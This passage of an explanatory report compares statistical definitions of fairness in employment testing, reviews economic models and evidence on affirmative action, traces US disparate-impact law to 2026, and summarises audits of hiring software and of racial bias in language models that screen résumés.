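| Equal prediction or equal risk | 49% | 34% | 0.69 |
| Constant ratio | 56% | 65% | 0.86 |
| Conditional probability | 56% | 65% | 0.86 |
| Equal selection rates | 44% | 65% | 0.26 |

The conditional probability definition requires trained workers in each group to have the same chance of getting the better job. Trained workers do equally well on the test whatever their group, so employers can comply by using one standard for everyone, which gives B workers the same reason to train as W workers. The constant ratio definition gradually leads to the same result. It requires fewer B hires while fewer B workers have trained, so employers never need to accept people who fail the test.

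These two rules reduce the employer's productivity somewhat in a single round, but here they increase it because they end a belief that was discouraging people from training. This result depends on the test measuring training equally well in both groups. In Case B, where equal performers score differently, Cole's rule requires a lower minority cutoff and could weaken incentives to train. Employers would also need to know how many of the applicants they rejected had trained.

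A color-blind standard would also end the stereotype in this model. Coate and Loury set that policy aside because a regulator usually cannot see everything an employer considered. That objection is weaker for a written test with recorded scores.

Experiments give some reason to doubt the patronizing equilibrium. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears. Where theory predicted the patronizing outcome, participants invested more than it predicted. The experimenters attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, paid firms to hire workers from a group that faced discrimination. The payments practically eliminated the discrimination,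 and their size and duration made little difference. Both experiments used simple, artificial markets in which nobody had to spend years acquiring a skill.

### A temporary rule for first jobs

In Coate and Loury's main model, training costs are the same for both groups. Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, drop that assumption. Their groups have the same distribution of ability, but training costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation. A group has a poor reputation when fewer of its members have recently done good work. The higher training costs represent unequal access to the resources people need to learn.

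Workers first choose how much to train. They then apply for entry-level jobs in what Hu and Chen call the temporary labor market, where firms can see how much each applicant has trained and must hire the same share of each group. Those hired decide whether to work hard. Hard work is easier for qualified workers and makes good results more likely. Later they move to a permanent labor market, where firms hire anyone with a good enough record and face no fairness constraint. Good results improve the group's reputation, which makes training easier for the next generation.

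Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge on the same reputation and share of good workers. Taking an equal share of each group means hiring people above the same level of ability in both. The disadvantaged group's hires may start with less training, but their results improve the group's reputation, and the difference in training costs shrinks. Eventually firms would hire equal shares even without the constraint.

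Under a single training standard, the inequality can last forever, because an able B worker may find the required training too expensive while a less able W worker can afford it. Color-blind hiring ends the stereotype in Coate and Loury's model but can preserve inequality in this one. The results differ because Coate and Loury assume that both groups face the same training costs, and this model does not.

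A second theorem compares the equal outcome with the outcomes under color-blind hiring and statistical discrimination, in which firms judge individuals partly by their group's average. The equal outcome leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, as long as firms still want more skilled workers at the highest wage. Otherwise, additional skilled workers push down the wage premium, so some of the workers who already had skilled jobs may be worse off.

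Hu and Chen avoid the patronizing trap largely through their assumptions. In their model, firms observe training directly, so nobody gets a first job without it, and workers must then perform well to keep earning the skilled wage. Their optimistic result also depends on training costs falling as a group's record at work improves. If poor schools stayed poor despite that improvement, the constraint might have to be permanent. The theorem also gives no duration for the "temporary" constraint, which could last decades where turnover is as slow as in a police force.

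### When being hired can hurt

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues modeled the effects of only one round of lending decisions. They compared a bank that maximizes profit with one that must approve equal shares of each group, or equal shares of the people in each group who would repay. The second rule is Cole's conditional probability applied to loans. Either rule can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

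A default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then improves the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it will lend only when the chance is above 80 percent. Lowering the bank's cutoff to two thirds would therefore help the people between those two figures, but lowering it further would harm the people it was supposed to help.

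The same reasoning applies to hiring if failing at a job damages a worker's prospects. In Case B, equal selection rates bring in about 16 minority applicants whom a single cutoff would reject. Their chances of success range from 46 to 66 percent and average about 55 percent. As a group they gain if a failure harms them no more than a success helps them. If a failure harms them twice as much as a success helps them, all 16 can expect to end up worse off.

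The lending numbers do not carry over to hiring, because a default lowers a credit score almost automatically, whereas a worker who fails has still earned wages and perhaps learned something. Liu and colleagues' model also leaves out the decision to train, so it cannot show whether a hiring rule helps a group in the long run.

### Measuring welfare instead of parity

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness serve the employer. They allow unequal hiring whenever it is explained by unequal productivity, meaning contribution to profit. An employer that could predict everyone's performance perfectly would satisfy most of these definitions by maximizing profit, however unequal the result. Kasy would instead judge a hiring rule by how it changes the lives of the people it affects, giving more weight to those who are worse off.

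Equal selection rates don't achieve this, because a job is only one part of a person's welfare. Suppose that in Case B a job adds 1 to anyone's welfare and past disadvantage subtracts 0.1 from every minority applicant's. If the employer hires 20 percent of each group, the minority group's average welfare is still 0.1 lower. To equalize the averages, the employer would have to hire 28 percent of minority applicants and 18 percent of majority applicants.

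Averages also hide differences within groups, and parity between groups does not account for them. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a $50,000 job is worth about four times as much to someone who would otherwise earn $20,000 as to someone who would otherwise earn $40,000.

To apply Kasy's approach, researchers would estimate how applicants with given characteristics fare with and without the job, then add up the weighted results under each hiring rule. They need cases where some applicants were hired and similar ones were rejected, which a strict cutoff does not provide. They also need to know what happened to the rejected applicants.

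Kasy is persuasive that parity is a poor substitute for welfare, but less persuasive in suggesting that the definitions stop conflicting when employers maximize profits. The proof compares the employer with one that knows in advance how everyone will perform. With a real test, which predicts performance imperfectly, the definitions still conflict. In Case B, the single cutoff is the most profitable rule available, yet it violates both Thorndike's and Cole's definitions.

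The method also assumes that hiring one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which rules out the feedback that Coate and Loury, and Hu and Chen, describe. A full welfare calculation would have to include people whose decision about whether to train depends on how employers treat others in their group.

### Federal contractors during and after affirmative action

In *Equality or lasting inequality?* (1990), political scientist Jan Blits and Linda Gottfredson opposed within-group scoring on grounds similar to Coate and Loury's pessimistic case. In Gottfredson's later summary, they argued that score adjustments would make permanent the inequalities they were meant to eliminate. In her own view, adjusting scores hides differences in skill and delays efforts to close them, such as training. She also warned about what employers would learn, because most of the poorly performing workers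 who passed after the adjustment in her carpenter simulation were Black.

That could reinforce a stereotype, but only evidence can show whether it makes inequality permanent. The best evidence comes from federal contractors. Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, required them to take affirmative action, and larger ones had to write plans and track their progress. According to the American Economic Association (2017), the order covered minorities with "requisite skills in an area in which the contractor can reasonably recruit". That standard is closer to Thorndike's constant ratio than to equal selection rates, because the target depends on how many people can do the work.

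Leonard (1985), in *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation*, compared 68,690 federal contractor and noncontractor establishments with over 16 million employees. Between 1974 and 1980, after adjustment for size, industry and other differences, employment grew 3.8 percent more at contractors than at noncontractors for Black men, 12.3 percent more for Black women and 1.2 percent less for white men. At establishments that the government reviewed for compliance, employment grew a further 7.9 percent for Black men and 6.1 percent for Black women. The government had barred only 26 contractors from federal work, its strongest penalty, and employers usually fell far short of their own hiring goals.

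Leonard also found no significant decline in the relative productivity of minority and female workers as their share of employment grew. He acknowledged that productivity was poorly measured, so his study could easily have missed a loss as small as those calculated for Case B.

*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) tests more directly whether the effect lasted after the obligation ended, using differences in when establishments started and stopped being contractors. Five years after regulation began, the Black share of employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It kept growing at a similar pace after regulation ended.

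Slow turnover alone cannot explain why the Black share kept rising. By the earlier formula for a changing workforce, the share rises only while it is higher among new hires than among existing employees. Unless Black employees had become much less likely to leave, these employers must have kept hiring differently after they no longer had to. This is evidence against the claim that gains disappear without a permanent preference.

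Miller attributes the persistence partly to better screening. An employer under pressure to hire more Black workers has more to gain from identifying the strongest applicants, and it can keep using the improved methods after the pressure ends. Kody Carmody, summarizing the study, notes that large employers spend more time on screening and have a higher Black share of employees, but that Miller could not rule out other explanations. Autor and Scarborough's retail study fits this account, since better information about applicants raised job tenure without reducing minority hiring.

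The estimated effect depends on the comparison. The Richmond Fed reports that Fidan Ana Kurtulus compared contractors with noncontractors in 2016 and found an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. Miller objected that noncontractors include former contractors. If those firms continue to hire more Black workers, the comparison understates the policy's effect. The objection is sound, but even Miller's 0.8 points is small compared with the change in Case B, where equal selection rates raise the minority share of the workforce by more than 10 points in five years.

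*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applies Miller's approach to Census data for 2000–2014 and finds that winning a federal contract no longer affected employment shares or hiring for any minority group. Employers may already have changed their methods, or the affirmative action obligation may have become a formality. The evidence that temporary pressure can have lasting effects therefore comes mainly from the late twentieth century, and from flexible goals rather than the strict equality that Coate and Loury modeled.

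## What US law allows and what hiring software measures

An American employer may follow equal prediction or equal risk as long as it holds every applicant to the same cutoff. It may not satisfy the other three definitions by setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants, because Congress banned that in 1991. But even with a single cutoff, applicants can challenge a test that rejects one racial group much more often than another. Companies that sell hiring software have worried mostly about these challenges, and this has shaped how they measure fairness.

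### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable even without intent if a practice that looks neutral, such as a test, disproportionately screens out one group and the needs of the job do not justify using it.

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Until 1965, the company confined Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the labor department, which paid the least. It then required a high school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of Black men in the state had finished high school. In another case, 58 percent of white test takers and 6 percent of Black test takers had passed a battery that included the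 same two tests. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but Duke Power still lost because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out the steps of a disparate-impact lawsuit today in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. Very few plaintiffs win at this last step, according to Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

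An employer cannot justify a test that eliminates Black candidates at a higher rate by promoting more of those who pass. Connecticut required candidates for promotion to supervisor to take a written examination, which 80 percent of the white candidates and 54 percent of the Black candidates passed. The state then promoted 23 percent of all its Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates was no defense, because Title VII also protected those whom the examination had eliminated.

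Discarding the results can be illegal too. In 2003, 58 percent of white candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed New Haven's exam for fire lieutenants. The city threw out the scores because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment. Before an employer takes race-conscious action to avoid a disparate impact case, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose one, and a gap in pass rates alone is not enough.

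### Two standards in the 1978 Guidelines

Four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies treat a test with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They usually judge adverse impact by the four-fifths threshold.

In Case B, an employer with a single cutoff hires 4.4 of 100 minority applicants and 95.6 of 400 majority applicants. The selection rates are 4.4 and 23.9 percent, so the ratio is

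4.4 / 23.9 = 0.18

which is far below 0.8. The other definitions do better, but only one of them passes.

| Definition applied to Case B | Minority selection rate | Majority selection rate | Ratio | Minority and majority cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prediction or equal risk | 4.4% | 23.9% | 0.18 | 0.71 for both |
| Constant ratio | 13.4% | 21.7% | 0.62 | 0.11 and 0.78 |
| Conditional probability | 16.4% | 20.9% | 0.78 | −0.02 and 0.81 |
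| Equal selection rates | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 | −0.16 and 0.84 |

An employer would have to hire 17 minority applicants to reach four-fifths, so even Cole's rule falls just short.

The ratio is a screening device, and under the Guidelines a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. Suppose the employer has a tenth of the Case B pool, with 10 minority and 40 majority applicants for 10 jobs, and hires no minority applicants. The ratio is zero, but a lottery would produce the same result about 8 percent of the time.

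The agencies used a different standard for unfairness. In their section on fairness, they describe a test as potentially unfair when one group characteristically scores lower and the difference in scores is not matched by a difference in job performance. Case A clearly fits this description because its groups perform equally well. Case B is harder to classify because its score gap of one standard deviation comes with a performance gap of half a standard deviation, so Thorndike would call the test unfair and Cleary would not.

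The agencies seem to have had Cleary's comparison in mind, because their remedy applies when members of a group perform better or worse than their scores would indicate. The employer may then replace the test, or change how it uses the test so that an applicant's chance of selection matches the chance of success, which is close to Guion's 1966 definition. The agencies also called fairness a developing concept and warned that studies of it need large numbers of employees. An employer whose test is fair by the agencies' own definition can still fail the four-fifths rule, and few employers have enough workers to find out whether their test is fair by that definition.

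The rules on cutoffs require stronger evidence from an employer that ranks applicants by score than from one that uses the same test pass-fail, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. This encourages employers to set a low cutoff. In Case B, however, a low cutoff followed by a lottery eliminated 72 percent of the gain from testing.

### The 1991 ban on separate cutoffs

In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII and placed the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion with the applicant in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. The Act also made it illegal to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoffs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

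The second provision ended within-group scoring at the employment offices. It also prohibits the cutoffs that the constant ratio, conditional probability and equal selection rates require in Case B. It prohibits the National Academies committee's performance-based adjustment too, and Darlington's bonus if an employer applies it to test scores. The purpose of an adjustment doesn't matter. An employer breaks the law whether it adds 0.75 points to minority scores to correct for the test's errors or a full point to fill a quota.

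The 1991 law permits equal prediction in Case B only because the two groups share a regression line, and therefore a cutoff. In Case A, equal prediction requires cutoffs of −0.16 for the minority group and 0.84 for the majority, and the employer hires 20 percent of each group. The law requires a single cutoff, which is 0.71. The employer then hires 4 minority applicants instead of 20, and the average performance of its hires falls from 0.70 to 0.67. The ban on separate cutoffs therefore reduces both minority hiring and productivity when a test underpredicts minority performance.

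More often, a single regression line slightly overpredicts Black workers' performance. Separate lines would then set a higher cutoff for Black applicants, which the ban prevents. Congress in effect required employers to follow Hunter and Schmidt's qualified individualism when using tests. The ban also prevents employers from using separate cutoffs to meet the equal risk definition when performance is harder to predict in one group.

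Employers have tried to get around the ban by banding scores, which means treating them as tied when the difference between them could easily be measurement error. On a test with a reliability of .90, two scores have to differ by about 0.88 standard deviations before the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. An employer that treats everyone in a band that wide as equal has a lot of freedom over whom to hire. Federal appeals courts upheld banding for San Francisco's police in 1992 and Chicago's firefighters in 2001, because every applicant with a given score falls into the same band. An employer that chooses by race within a band is subject to the ordinary rules on disparate treatment.

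Those rules have allowed some racial preferences. In 1979 the Supreme Court let a private employer reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, as a voluntary and temporary remedy in a trade that had excluded them. The 1991 law did not affect court-ordered remedies or lawful affirmative action plans. The Court has since become much more hostile to racial preferences, so it is uncertain how many are still allowed.

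### Federal enforcement in 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop that theory of liability. Trump had already revoked the order whose effects Leonard and Miller studied, which required federal contractors to take affirmative action.

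The EEOC adopted a new enforcement plan on June 4, 2026. Colosimo, in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, reports that the plan makes disparate impact a low priority and targets racial quotas and diverse-slate requirements. The agency would now be likely to investigate an employer that used equal selection rates as a quota, while an employer with a ratio of 0.18 would face little risk of federal enforcement.

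Five days later, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Guidelines unconstitutional. It reasoned that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. It also argued that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers liable for results alone will hire by race to protect themselves. The Office therefore treated disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden intent. On this reading, aptitude tests are presumed to be job related, and the employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

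Case B lends some support to the claim about pressure. An employer that hires 17 minority applicants instead of 4 avoids the four-fifths trigger and loses only about 4 percent of the gain from testing. A validation study is expensive by comparison. By the opinion's count, 34 pieces of documentation are essential under the Guidelines for a study relating scores to performance. A cautious employer might well prefer adjusting its hiring to running such a study.

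The opinion's reading of the statute is weaker. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" job relatedness and business necessity, and it defines that word to include the burden of persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that tests are job related. The Office of Legal Counsel relies partly on a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, which interpreted a different law.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII, private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. A rejected applicant can still sue, and a judge may read the statute differently, so the Justice Department was too reassuring when it told businesses that they could now use aptitude tests without fear of violating Title VII simply because results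 differ between groups. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

Federal agencies are moving to drop the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed them from its regulations effective July 31 but still requires selection methods to be job related and professionally developed. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* explains that the change has limited practical impact on private employers. The EEOC's version still covers those employers, but by October the commission had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's regulatory agenda lists November 2026 for final action on the interpretive parts,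 as Berkshire Associates' *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Publishes Regulatory Agenda* reports.

Rescission would matter less than it might seem, because the four-fifths rule never had the force of a statute. The EEOC acknowledges that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which larger employers list their workers by race, sex and job category. That change could do more than rescission to hide adverse impact. Researchers have used such reports to measure Black employment at federal contractors, and they would lose the data for similar studies.

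### State and city rules on automated hiring

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses one to substantially assist or replace its own judgment must have an independent auditor check it every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor reports each group's selection rate divided by the highest group rate, for race, sex and combinations of the two. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.18 and keep using the tool.

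If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested. This can greatly understate adverse impact. In Case B, about 21 percent of minority applicants and 57 percent of majority applicants score above the overall median, for a ratio of 0.36. But the employer hires only the top fifth of applicants, and the ratio of the two groups' hiring rates is half as large.

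Compliance seems poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers in 2024 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool falls under the law, so a missing report may mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. An employer with a bad ratio also has a reason not to publish it, since applicants could use it in a lawsuit.

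Illinois went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating by race or another protected characteristic, and from using zip codes as a substitute for one. California regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defense. Neither state tells employers which of the five definitions to use.

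Job applicants can also sue the companies that make the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and been rejected for all of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims go forward on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

### What vendors and auditors measure

Hiring software usually predicts an applicant's suitability from a résumé, a questionnaire, a game or a recorded interview, using patterns in data on earlier applicants or employees. In a common method described by Raghavan and Kim, the developer trains a model and compares selection rates across groups. If the rates differ significantly, the developer removes the data that contribute most to the difference and retrains the model, repeating this until the rates no longer differ significantly. Most vendors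 therefore work toward a loose version of equal selection rates, although the 1991 law would not let them reach it by adjusting the scores.

The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants with computer games, promised its clients models that met this benchmark. In 2021, Christo Wilson and colleagues, including pymetrics staff, audited whether the company did what it said. Such an audit can confirm that a vendor applies its chosen measure correctly, but not that the measure is a good one.

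Elizabeth Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argued in 2022 that computer scientists had mistaken one part of the law for the whole. Software packages for checking fairness compute the ratio of selection rates and label it "disparate impact". In court, a low ratio is only the first step in a case, and the employer can still justify the test. Federal agencies used a rule of thumb about this ratio to decide where to investigate, but programmers turned it into a requirement for models. Watkins, McKenna and Chen call this "epistemic trespassing", which means applying an idea in a field where the conditions that made it sensible no longer hold.

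Raghavan and Kim make the same legal point and add several statistical ones. Suppose two firms each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10 of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have shown adverse impact against men. Neither firm's gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a court might not find the evidence sufficient in either case.

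The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A firm that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants fails, with a ratio of 0.75. A firm that hires 90 percent and 73 percent passes, with a ratio of 0.81, even though the gap between the groups is 17 percentage points instead of 0.5. A developer can therefore get a higher ratio by measuring it at a low passing score. In Case B, a passing score of −2 gives a ratio of 0.86, which passes. But if the employer then interviews people in order of score until it has filled its 100 jobs, it hires only 4 minority applicants.

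More fundamentally, selection rates contain no information about performance, so an auditor who sees only those rates cannot tell a biased test from an unbiased one. In Case A the test underpredicts minority performance by half a standard deviation, and in Case B it predicts equally well for everyone. Test scores are identical in the two cases, so a single cutoff gives a ratio of 0.18 in both.

Developers can often do better, because they train their models on people whose later performance is on record. Raghavan and Kim therefore want regulators to require a combination of measures before a model is used. A developer could check Cleary's definition by comparing forecasts with performance in each group, or Cole's by comparing good performers' scores across groups. Like the older validation studies, both checks rely on people an employer has already selected and assume that supervisors rated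 them fairly.

### Whether machine learning can reduce adverse impact

Machine learning lets developers combine information in many more ways than a single test score does, which raised hopes that it could reduce adverse impact without losing validity. In 2023 Nan Zhang and colleagues reported three investigations of that possibility in *Reducing Subgroup Differences in Personnel Selection Through the Application of Machine Learning*.

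The first concerned statistical adjustments that shrink the gap between groups' scores. Zhang and colleagues showed that making such an adjustment to a model that is accurate for both groups necessarily creates predictive bias. As with the National Academies committee's adjustment, equal adjusted scores no longer predict equal performance. In Case A, the same adjustment would instead remove a bias. Zhang and colleagues also found that adjusting a complicated model can lower its validity and penalize high-scoring members of the minority group it was meant to help.

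In the second investigation, they changed the model's training data, which reduced the gap only slightly and made the model slightly less accurate. In the third, they extended a method for weighting predictors so that an employer can balance three goals, such as validity, group differences and cost, instead of two. They concluded that machine learning is unlikely to solve the problem of adverse impact but may bring small improvements.

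Other researchers are more hopeful. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023), by Christopher Rottman and colleagues, demonstrated two methods that reduce group differences while largely keeping validity. One removes predictors step by step, and the other penalizes the model for group differences during training. Both work best when a model has hundreds of overlapping predictors, because it can then drop one that differs between groups and get most of the same information from another. Raghavan and Kim likewise cite evidence that developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but differ in adverse impact. Choosing the one with the least adverse impact sacrifices almost no accuracy, but any further reduction in adverse impact would make the model less accurate.

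A model that cannot use race may also reduce the gap by rewarding traits that are unrelated to the work. Zachary Lipton and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with a hypothetical employer that wants to hire more women but may not consider sex. Its software learns to reward long hair, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women. The researchers showed that openly setting a different cutoff for each group gives a better trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates, but that is the one method the 1991 US law clearly forbids.

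The indirect methods may now be risky too. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if the employer took it to change the racial balance. Taken literally, this would cover a developer that drops a predictor because Black applicants score lower on it. Yet at the third step of a disparate impact case, an employer can lose for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer can find such an alternative only by comparing the options' effects on each group, and courts have not settled how far an employer may go in making that comparison.

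### Audits of language models

Employers have also begun to use language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read résumés. A language model may not have been trained on the employer's own hiring data, so there may be no validity study and no record of selection rates. Researchers test these models by giving them the same résumé under names common among Black Americans and names common among white Americans.

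In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that match documents by the similarity of their contents. They combined more than 500 résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations and looked at which names appeared most often among the closest matches. The models significantly favored names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9 percent. In some comparisons, Black men were at a disadvantage in every test. These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure how large the differences were.

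In 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs, with experience, education and names assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and Black men lower scores than similarly qualified white men. The researchers estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

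The four-fifths rule would often miss an effect of this size. If an employer hires 20 percent of white men and the model's bias reduces the rate for equally qualified Black men by 3 percentage points, the ratio is 0.85, which passes. At a hiring rate of 10 percent, the same reduction gives a ratio of 0.70, which fails. The legal problem is the same in both cases, because a tool that marks down a résumé for the applicant's name treats applicants differently by race.

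Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a bias in the opposite direction, also in 2025. They made the hiring task more realistic for several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in plainer tests, no longer prevented bias. The models recommended Black applicants for interviews more often than white applicants, and women more often than men, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points. In open models, they then found the internal patterns of activity that represented race and sex and neutralized them, which usually reduced the gap to less than 1 percentage point.

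Under US law, a hiring preference for Black applicants is as unlawful as one against them. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than others to prove discrimination.

The audits reached different results partly because they used different models, which their makers have since replaced, and partly because the tasks differed. The result changed direction when Karvonen and Marks added ordinary details about an employer, which suggests that a result from one set of instructions is a poor guide to results from another. An employer would have to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test after each update.

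Swapping names also can show only whether a model reacts to race when everything else on the résumé stays the same. Real applicants' résumés differ in schooling, experience and much else, so a model that ignored names completely could still select 4 percent of minority applicants and 24 percent of the majority, as the test in Case B does. None of these three audits followed applicants into a job, so they cannot show whether a model's scores predict Black and white workers' performance equally well, or how many able applicants the model rejects.
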